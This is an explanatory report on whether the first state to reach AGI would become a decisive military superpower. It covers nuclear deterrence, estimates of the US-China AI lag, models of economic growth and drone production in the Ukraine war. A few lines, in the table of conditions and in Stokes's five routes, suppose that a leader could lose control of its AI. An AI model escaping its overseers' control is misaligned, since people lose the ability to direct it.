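# Would the first country to reach artificial general intelligence become a decisive military superpower?

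## What does the claim say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some strategists and AI developers argue that the first country to build it would gain a military advantage no rival could counter. They expect AI to do the work of weapons scientists, automated factories to build the weapons, and robots to replace soldiers. A government could then fight without losing many of its own citizens, so going to war would do it little political harm. Some go further and argue that nuclear weapons would no longer protect other countries.

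In this report, "the leader" is the first state to have AGI, and "a rival" is a major power that does not yet have it. Most authors treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival, some because they expect that order and others because they fear the reverse.

### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

Most people who make the claim have something stronger than AGI in mind: superintelligence, or AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields and works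 alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The military worry comes from the number of copies, because millions of tireless weapons engineers would help a defence ministry far more than one clever adviser.

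Arguments that AGI would lead to superintelligence usually rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. Each generation of AI would design a better successor, in less time than the generation before. Rendall and colleagues note that the feedback loop could also involve hardware, with AI designing better chips and helping factories make more of them.

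The claim depends heavily on progress speeding up after a country reaches AGI. If progress continues at its ordinary pace, rivals have time to catch up before the difference matters much on a battlefield. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion led by KatjaGrace of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought very fast change could give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

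### Nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it expects the harm from nuclear retaliation to outweigh anything it could gain. The threat is believable only if some of the defender's nuclear weapons would survive a first attack, so nuclear powers want a second-strike capability, which is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after being hit. When two hostile states both have this capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction.

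Nuclear weapons survive attack mainly by being hard to find or hard to destroy. Submarines hide under the ocean, mobile launchers move about on land, and concrete protects missiles in silos. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation must attempt a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. The strike has to be close to perfect, since one surviving missile submarine can carry enough warheads to wreck a country's largest cities. A state may therefore not dare to invade a nuclear-armed country that is far weaker by every ordinary measure.

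### Where the claim comes from

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes it as technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to "achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum's short encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that achieving domination may be much harder than gaining the ability to threaten destruction.

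The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is the natural test case, and the readers in KatjaGrace's group argued over it. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and building more before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would more likely have led it to invade the rest of Europe. Neither view can be tested, but the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not get the Soviet Union to obey it.

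Politicians took up the theme a few years after Bostrom. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also called a monopoly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*), so the line was not a declaration of intent, although people repeat it as one. He predicted wars between drones in which the side that lost its drones would have no choice but to surrender (Associated Press, 2017, *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'*).

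Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the fullest statement of the claim in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that superintelligence applied to military research could compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade, while a growing number of robot factories built billions of drones. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks but won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

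The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological lead can do to an army in the open desert, but weaker evidence about imposing one's will on a country, because the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner needs a separate argument for states that have them. He expects improved sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to infiltrate and sabotage nuclear forces, and factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He concludes that "it would simply be no contest", though he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down.

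Amodei is more cautious. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. By 2026 he was describing a swarm of millions or billions of autonomous drones as potentially "an unbeatable army". He says only that he is not sure nuclear deterrence would hold against such an opponent, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also stresses the domestic danger that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

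The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea in its 2024 report. It recommended that the United States fund a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues quote a slogan that President Donald Trump used in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not specify what the winner would gain.

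There is little evidence that Beijing sees the contest in the same terms. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had cited no evidence that China was pursuing AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it would pursue such an advantage. The Party seemed to be interested mostly in particular applications of AI and to want, more generally, to lead in the technology and benefit from it economically and militarily. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues likewise judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

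### Three outcomes that people run together

"Decisive military superpower" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often ends up supporting another.

The mildest version of the claim is that the leader becomes the strongest state, with the best forces in the world, and can expect to do well in most wars, though with losses. Ranking first does not determine how much others have to obey, and countries that have held this position before gained less from it than one might expect. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and failed to get the political results it wanted.

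Conventional dominance, which goes much further, is the ability to defeat any opponent in a non-nuclear war while nuclear deterrence still holds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "subnuclear dominance" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They suggest it might come from weapons such as next-generation drones, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices that disable electronics, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. A country with conventional dominance could subdue most of the world, but it would still risk nuclear retaliation if it threatened the survival of a nuclear power.

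A decisive advantage would remove that last restraint, letting the leader impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly". They list different breakthroughs for it, each of which would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Examples are sensors that expose submarines, the ability to pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile defence that stops whatever a rival fires back.

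The difference between the second and third outcomes is easy to underestimate because both begin with the same drones and factories. More and better drones can take a country from the first outcome to the second. They can take it to the third only if they can also find and destroy nuclear weapons that a rival has spent decades learning to hide, or stop those weapons after launch.

### The chain of conditions

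The full claim, with robots, cheap wars and no effective nuclear reply, is a chain. The table sets out which links each outcome requires.

| What has to be true | Strongest state | Conventional dominance | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is large and lasts | A modest lead may do | Yes | Yes |
| The lead becomes robots in large numbers | Helpful | Yes, unless other weapons do the job | Yes, unless other weapons do the job |
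| Robots make war politically cheap | No | Not to have it, but to use it often | Not to have it, but to make threats believable |
| The robots win against a capable opponent | No | Yes | Yes |
| The leader neutralises nuclear retaliation, or retaliation does not matter | No | No | Yes |
| Rivals do not intervene in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The leader keeps control of its machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

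The step about domestic politics concerns a government's willingness to fight, while the other steps concern its ability. A country might be able to defeat every rival but have voters who won't accept a war, or it might face little opposition at home and still lose. In its popular form, the claim is that robots would solve both problems, which may or may not be true.

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without robots. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might shut down an opponent's military before any drone army exists. Amodei suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda could take over a country without creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. The country's missiles would still work, but its ability to retaliate would not matter. So if a step in the middle of the argument fails, the robot-army version of the claim fails, but not every version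 does.

Because the claim requires all seven links to hold, it can be much less likely than any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link had an 80 percent chance of holding and that the links were independent. All seven would then hold about 21 percent of the time. Conventional dominance doesn't require the links on political consequences and nuclear retaliation, so its probability would be about 33 percent. But the links are not independent. A very large lead would make most of them more likely together, which raises the overall probability. It would also give rivals a stronger reason to act early, and a leader hurrying to stay ahead may take less care over controlling its AI. Both of these effects lower the probability.

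### Who takes which side

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do. The "dominance doctrine" is that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else, and Aschenbrenner is its clearest representative. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine", such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), largely agree with him about the speed and power of AI but disagree with him about whether anyone could control it. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much of the work people do but leave the balance between states broadly intact. The philosopher David Thorstad's arguments against an intelligence explosion are one of the main supports for this view, though he may not hold it himself.

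That sorting leaves out several people who accept that AI may become very powerful but doubt a particular step in the argument. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. The AI policy specialist Helen Toner is among those who expect espionage to erode the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks likely to produce a strategic monopoly, and they want governments to make the threat of sabotage explicit enough to deter such projects.

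People also disagree about what to do, which is often mistaken for a disagreement about the facts. Mateusz separates the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from three others: that American supremacy would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing is its best option once other countries react. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the last. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the last claim in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that racing would damage the national security of the country pursuing it.

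## How large would the first country's lead be?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones. Whether a lead of that size would let one country dominate another depends on how fast the leader's power grows once it has AGI, and how soon the rival's power starts growing in the same way. Half a year would matter little if power grew only as fast as factories might multiply. But it could matter a great deal if power grew as fast as some researchers expect AI software to improve during an intelligence explosion, at least until the leader ran short of something that software can't supply.

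### What a lead of months is worth

Suppose two countries start with equal output. The leader reaches AGI and its output begins to double every T years, while the rival's output stays flat for L years and then doubles at the same rate. The leader's output doubles L/T times during the lag, so it reaches 2^(L/T) times the rival's output and stays at that ratio. If output doubles every year, a four-month lag leaves the leader with about 1.26 times the rival's output, and a three-year lag leaves it with 8 times as much.

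The table applies this formula to the shortest, average and longest lags that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured between Chinese and American models since 2023.

| Rival's lag | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 7 months | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
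| 14 months | 2.2 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 128 to 1 | 16,384 to 1 |

The column that applies depends on what is growing. For physical capital such as machines and buildings, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay, estimates a doubling time of about one year after AGI. AI software already improves faster than that. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, cites an estimate that better algorithms double "effective compute" about every six months, so the same chips can do the work of twice as many. If AI took over AI research, software might progress three to six times as fast, doubling effective compute every month or two. A seven-month lag in software, which is a factor of 2.2 today, would then be a factor of 11 to 128.

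With 128 times as much effective compute, the leader would have far better software and weapon designs, but perhaps one and a half times as many factories to build the weapons in. Aschenbrenner thinks that would be enough to upset the military balance. He argues in Situational Awareness that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and still keep the balance, but not in superintelligence. The leader would still have to test and manufacture each new weapon, though, and factories and materials limit how fast that can happen.

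The formula also assumes that both countries start with equal industrial output. If the rival starts with twice the leader's output and lags by four months, it still has about 1.6 times as much as the leader, who would need a year's head start to match it. This matters because China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece of April 2026.

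The result changes most if the rival's growth never speeds up. If two countries start equal, and the leader doubles every year while the rival doubles every ten years, the ratio between them after t years is 2^(0.9t). It reaches 10 to 1 after about 3.7 years and 100 to 1 after about 7.4. Under ordinary exponential growth, a rival therefore falls much further behind if it is permanently prevented from speeding up than if it does so a few months late.

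### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests. Only American models have topped it since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Two other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months in December 2026. Inc. Russia reported that NIST, the American standards institute, had judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April. The Cipher Brief gives a much lower figure of two to three months.

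Percentages from benchmarks make the race look much closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford University's estimate of a 2.7 percent gap in April. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had found a 3 percent gap, down from 9 percent in May. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese one 47, and that the lag might be growing to nine months. A percentage gap is a poor measure of time, because the last few points on a test may take a month or a year to gain. The estimates in months are more useful for judging a head start.

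Even the estimates in months depend on the method. Companies release models in jumps, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth curve drawn through them all. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing with the nearest model overestimates or underestimates the lag, depending on which neighbour the analyst picks.

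Epoch AI's comparison of closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has a similar problem. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. But the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Either way, a country with no leading AI company of its own can get strong AI within a year, as long as developers keep publishing it. A government would probably forbid publication if it believed its AI gave it a military advantage.

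China has stayed this close with far fewer chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, and argues that China could not keep up without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and several leading Chinese companies deny that it explains their progress.

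If rivals keep up largely by copying, a leader that hid its best model and closed the other channels might get further ahead than the measured lag. Its chips also give it an advantage that a lag in months doesn't capture. If both countries devoted the same share of their chips to running the finished model, a rival that stole it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. But Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which would make American controls less effective over time.

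### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Epoch AI's index shows one clear acceleration, which followed the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The rise has been linear, whereas a strong feedback loop might be expected to make it speed up.

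That is only weak evidence against a feedback loop. Research may be getting harder, with AI's help only offsetting the added difficulty, and nobody knows how an index point translates into research speed. The evaluation group METR assessed AI's effect on research at Anthropic in November 2026, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count that assessment among the recent updates suggesting that powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had thought.

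### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought considers a country that never attacks anyone but grows until every other economy is negligible by comparison. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. After AGI, though, a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and so more workers. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy.

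The essay uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. If a leader with an output of 1 starts out growing at 10 percent a year, a rival half its size starts at 5 percent. After five years the leader's output is 2 and the rival's is 0.67, so the leader has gone from twice the rival's output to three times. After nine years it has 11 times the rival's output. Under the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite after ten years, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only the period before some physical limit slows growth.

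Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade grow as one economy. If the United States stayed at about 25 percent of world output, the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. Forethought thinks an AI leader could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (This figure is right if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

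Forethought takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, train on the answers of an AI they rent, or send spies. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by having their AI tell, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer.

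Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips. It does not consider the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

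A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would be easier than that. Once AI systems do all the research, no human employee knows anything worth leaking, and a rival can't place a human spy among the researchers. On this view, a head start of years, or perhaps months, would be enough. The argument is stronger for algorithms than for hardware, since competitors could still take apart and study a robot sold abroad. And if software progress levelled off while factories still took years to build, followers would have time to catch up.

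Sytsma simulated the opposing effects of feedback and copying by running a model of two economies 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and drew the other values at random from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in 20 to 24 percent of runs. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader had a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap widened so slowly that the leader was only about 30 percent richer at the end.

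These are shares of simulated runs, not probabilities, because Sytsma chose the parameter ranges. The parameter that determines whether a lead in AI reinforces itself ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero amounts to an intelligence explosion. Values are drawn evenly from that range, so about five in eight runs include an explosion by assumption. These runs make up 96 percent of the hundredfold outcomes. In nearly all the other hundredfold outcomes, the leader reinvested its extra income in hardware to run more AI, and learned from running it.

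Comparing the runs is more informative. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap widened, but it made the widening more extreme. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold advantage, and rivals are unlikely to do nothing for that long. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under control.

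### Does power go to the inventor or the adopter?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the focus on who reaches AGI first is a mistake. AI, like the steam engine or electricity, is a general-purpose technology, so nearly every part of an economy can use it. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread such technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions, and that education mattered because it widened the pool of people who could put the technologies to use.

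In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use electricity as a case study of how general-purpose technologies affect military power. They argue that theories of military innovation focus too much on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, when the deepest military changes arguably come from general-purpose technologies. If AI resembles electricity more than nuclear weapons, an army would gain little on the day its country builds AGI, and would benefit gradually as thousands of units, depots and suppliers learned to use it.

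People who accept this argument still disagree about who would benefit. Ding finds the United States better placed than China because more of its training institutions meet a basic standard of quality, and he recommends "running fast" over restricting China's access to technology (CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* summarises his position). A writer in The Cipher Brief thinks China is probably adopting AI faster, citing cheap models, more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and rapid construction of power stations.

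AGI might break the historical pattern of slow adoption. In Ding's account, adoption is slow because skilled people are scarce, and AGI could by definition do much of an engineer's thinking. It could rewrite old software, train staff and plan the conversion of a factory, so adoption might take years rather than the decades electricity took. Armies would still have to buy equipment, test it and learn to trust it, and a general may not want to hand over decisions to a system he has never seen in battle. Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that a lead of months would matter by itself, but we can't infer from it how long adoption would take when the technology itself helps.

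*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view by asking how AGI would turn into power. Stokes lists five routes: faster growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and wider political effects. He includes loss of control because AGI could also reduce a country's power. On each route, the AI has to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and he warns that turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

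### Would anyone know that a country had reached AGI?

Stokes divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The claim that the first country would become a decisive military superpower concerns the third phase. He adds that the phases might blur together if AGI has no clear starting point or if nobody can observe its arrival.

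The lead is hard to measure because sources define AGI differently. CNAS describes it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Third Way's *What Is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 model qualified in 2025, but notes that experts had reached no consensus on what would count. By Cowen's standard, the United States has had AGI since 2025 without gaining the power to dictate to China.

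The AI systems of 2026 are too uneven to settle the argument. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford findings, the best models beat humans on some tests of science and coding, while robots succeed at only 12 percent of real-world tasks. People could reasonably disagree about whether such systems are AGI, depending on whether they want AI to do research or replace soldiers. The Cipher Brief's writer concludes that no single AI threshold confers a decisive advantage.

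Rivals would also find it hard to detect from outside that a country had reached AGI. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) reports Stokes's view that AI is in many respects harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, power supplies and skilled staff all have civilian uses. China is investing heavily in AI that acts in the physical world, which some researchers consider another path to general intelligence, and American analysts who watched only for a better chatbot could miss an advance of that kind.

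Without a recognisable threshold, governments have no agreed point at which a lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. She reports that nobody had a clear answer, and that the policies they favoured implied a larger lead was always better.

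## Could AGI supply an army of robots?

A country that had just reached AGI would have much better software but the same factories as before. AGI could take over much of the thinking that soldiers, engineers and planners do. But a robot army would also need motors, explosives and trucks, and it would keep losing them in battle. The country could probably build such an army eventually, but not much of it during a head start of a few months.

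### What a robot army needs

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. Someone may steer it remotely, or it may be autonomous. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Building a vast army without recruiting people would require a lot of autonomy, because remotely piloted machines still need pilots.

| Requirement | What AGI could supply directly | What would still take factories, materials or time |
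|---|---|---|
| Control software | Code, training in simulation, unlimited copies | Combat data, field tests, chips small enough to carry |
| Bodies | Designs and production plans | Motors, gears, batteries, sensors, assembly lines |
| Munitions | Designs for warheads and fuses | Explosives, propellant, plants that can handle them safely |
| Energy | Schedules for charging and refuelling | Batteries, generators and fuel near the front |
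| Communications | Better ways to route around jamming | Radios, relays, satellites, cable |
| Repair and supply | Diagnosis of faults, delivery plans | Spare parts, transport, and people or robots to do the work |

AGI helps most with the software. An army can copy a trained program onto a million machines at almost no cost, whereas it has to train every recruit separately. However, the most capable AI models run in data centres, on far more hardware than a small drone can lift. An army could link the drone to the data centre by radio, though an enemy can jam the signal. Or it could load the drone with a smaller program written by AGI, which would work without a link but be much less capable than the AGI itself.

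### What Ukraine and Russia have built

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on large uncrewed forces, and both sides built theirs without AGI. Most of their drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said in June 2026 that Russian manufacturers could make more than 15,000 of them a day, about as many as they made in a month in 2023 (Világgazdaság, *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország*, 2026). That rate would give about 5.5 million a year. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks Russia plans to make 7.3 million in 2026 (VTC News, *Nga tăng tốc sản xuất máy bay không người lái*, 2026).

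Estimates of Ukrainian drone output differ by a factor of two. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, put planned production of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). But independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) estimate that Ukraine built about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and is on track for 5 or 6 million in 2026. The lower estimates are safer to use because Ukrainian officials are asking allies to pay for more production and have a reason to make their industry look large.

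Long-range drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations, are much scarcer. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January that Russia was making more than 400 a day, or about 146,000 a year (UNN, *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily*, 2026). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reported in October that Russia had ordered over 100,000 drones for the year. Ukrainian intelligence saw the order as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences.

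Ukraine contracted 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). Zelensky wants 50,000 by the end of the year. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January. Most were simple supply runs through areas where FPV drones had made ordinary trucks too dangerous to use. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to log every trip.

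Those mission counts are low for the number of robots ordered. If half of the 25,000 robots had reached the front and were still working in October, they would have averaged only about two and a half trips each that month. Deliveries may be far behind contracts, the robots may not last long, or many may be sitting unused.

Some robots have also done the work of infantry. In late 2025, a single ground robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). In April 2026, Zelensky said that ground robots and drones had captured an enemy position with no infantry and no Ukrainian casualties, and in May, National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified Russian position in the same way (News Anyway). These are Ukrainian accounts of small actions. They show that machines can take and hold a position, but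 not that they could occupy a city or replace an army.

### How many machines would be in service?

A country can make millions of drones a year and have far fewer at any one time, because it loses them almost as fast as it makes them. If production and losses are steady, the number in service is

N = P × L,

where P is yearly production and L is the average service life in years. Four million drones a year lasting one month each keep 4,000,000 × 1/12, or about 333,000, in service.

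| Drones made per year | Each lasts 1 week | Each lasts 1 month | Each lasts 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million (analysts' estimate for Ukraine, 2025) | 77,000 | 333,000 | 1 million |
| 5.5 million (Russia's claimed FPV rate) | 105,000 | 458,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10 million (Zelensky's claim for Ukraine) | 192,000 | 833,000 | 2.5 million |

The one-month service life is an assumption, and the estimate depends on it as much as on production. An FPV drone usually explodes on its first successful flight, so it spends most of its service life in a crate or a van. By the same formula, a country that makes 4 million drones a year and whose stock isn't growing loses or uses up about 11,000 a day.

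333,000 drones also couldn't do all the work of 333,000 soldiers. A small drone can kill someone in a trench, but it can't search a cellar, guard prisoners or run a checkpoint for a month. Those jobs would require robots with more capable bodies, perhaps humanoid ones, and hardly any exist yet.

### How many people and how much money?

A remotely piloted machine needs a person's attention for as long as it is moving. In July 2025 Oleksandr Yabchanka, a captain in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said that every ground robot needed a crew and that robots had so far reduced the risk to his soldiers but not their number (*Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*, Verkkouutiset). The robot that held a position for 45 days was alone there, but its unit had to reload and maintain it every 48 hours, or about 22 times. A year after Yabchanka spoke, a company commander with the call sign Grek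 told reporters that robots were letting fewer soldiers coordinate the same work. Robots may therefore now save some labor, but *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that Ukraine still needs trained operators.

Russia's plans also suggest that more drones need more people. Its separate uncrewed forces had 80,000 personnel at the start of 2026, and Syrskyi said Russia planned to increase them to 165,500 during the year and to almost 210,000 by 2030. If Russia reached 165,500 and met its planned output of 7.3 million FPV drones, it would have about 44 drones a year for each member of those forces. The ratio is probably lower, because ordinary infantry units fly drones too.

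Partial autonomy lets one person direct several machines at once, and Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reports that some Pentagon programmes aim to do this. Other systems may need no pilot. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites American officials who said that Russia was building Lancet drones that could circle and pick their own targets, and that China was developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input. People would still have to transport, arm and launch these weapons.

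Suppose, for illustration, that each ground robot needs one driver and three people to load, repair and transport it. Ten robots then need 40 people. They would need 31 if one person could supervise all ten, and 30 if they were fully autonomous, so removing the drivers saves only a quarter of the people. To manage with hardly any recruits, the army would also need robots that could do the support work. That work requires manual skill and general competence, so AGI would matter more here than better targeting software.

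Drones are cheap to buy. The US Army expects to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or about $2,900 each, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). By comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of American service members. There are roughly two million of them, including reservists, so each costs about $100,000 a year.

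The pay and benefits of one service member would therefore buy about 34 small drones a year. But if each drone lasted a month, only about three would be in service at any time, and the army would still have to pay the people who flew and maintained them. A drone force is much cheaper than soldiers if it is mostly kept in storage, but fighting every day would greatly reduce the savings. A government can also expand a drone force without training anyone for months or paying pensions for decades.

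### Jamming, deception and unfamiliar conditions

Jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot can make the drone useless. One countermeasure is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unreels as it flies, which radio jamming can't affect. Kirichenko writes that Russia's fibre-optic drones have extended the danger zone deep behind Ukrainian lines, and that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones.

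Autonomy is the other countermeasure, since a drone that needs no instructions doesn't need a link to its pilot. A commander would therefore want it most where an enemy can disrupt communications. But drones in a swarm also have to share information with each other, and the enemy can jam those links too. Fully autonomous coordination of large numbers of drones remains a technical challenge, particularly under such disruption, according to Fox News.

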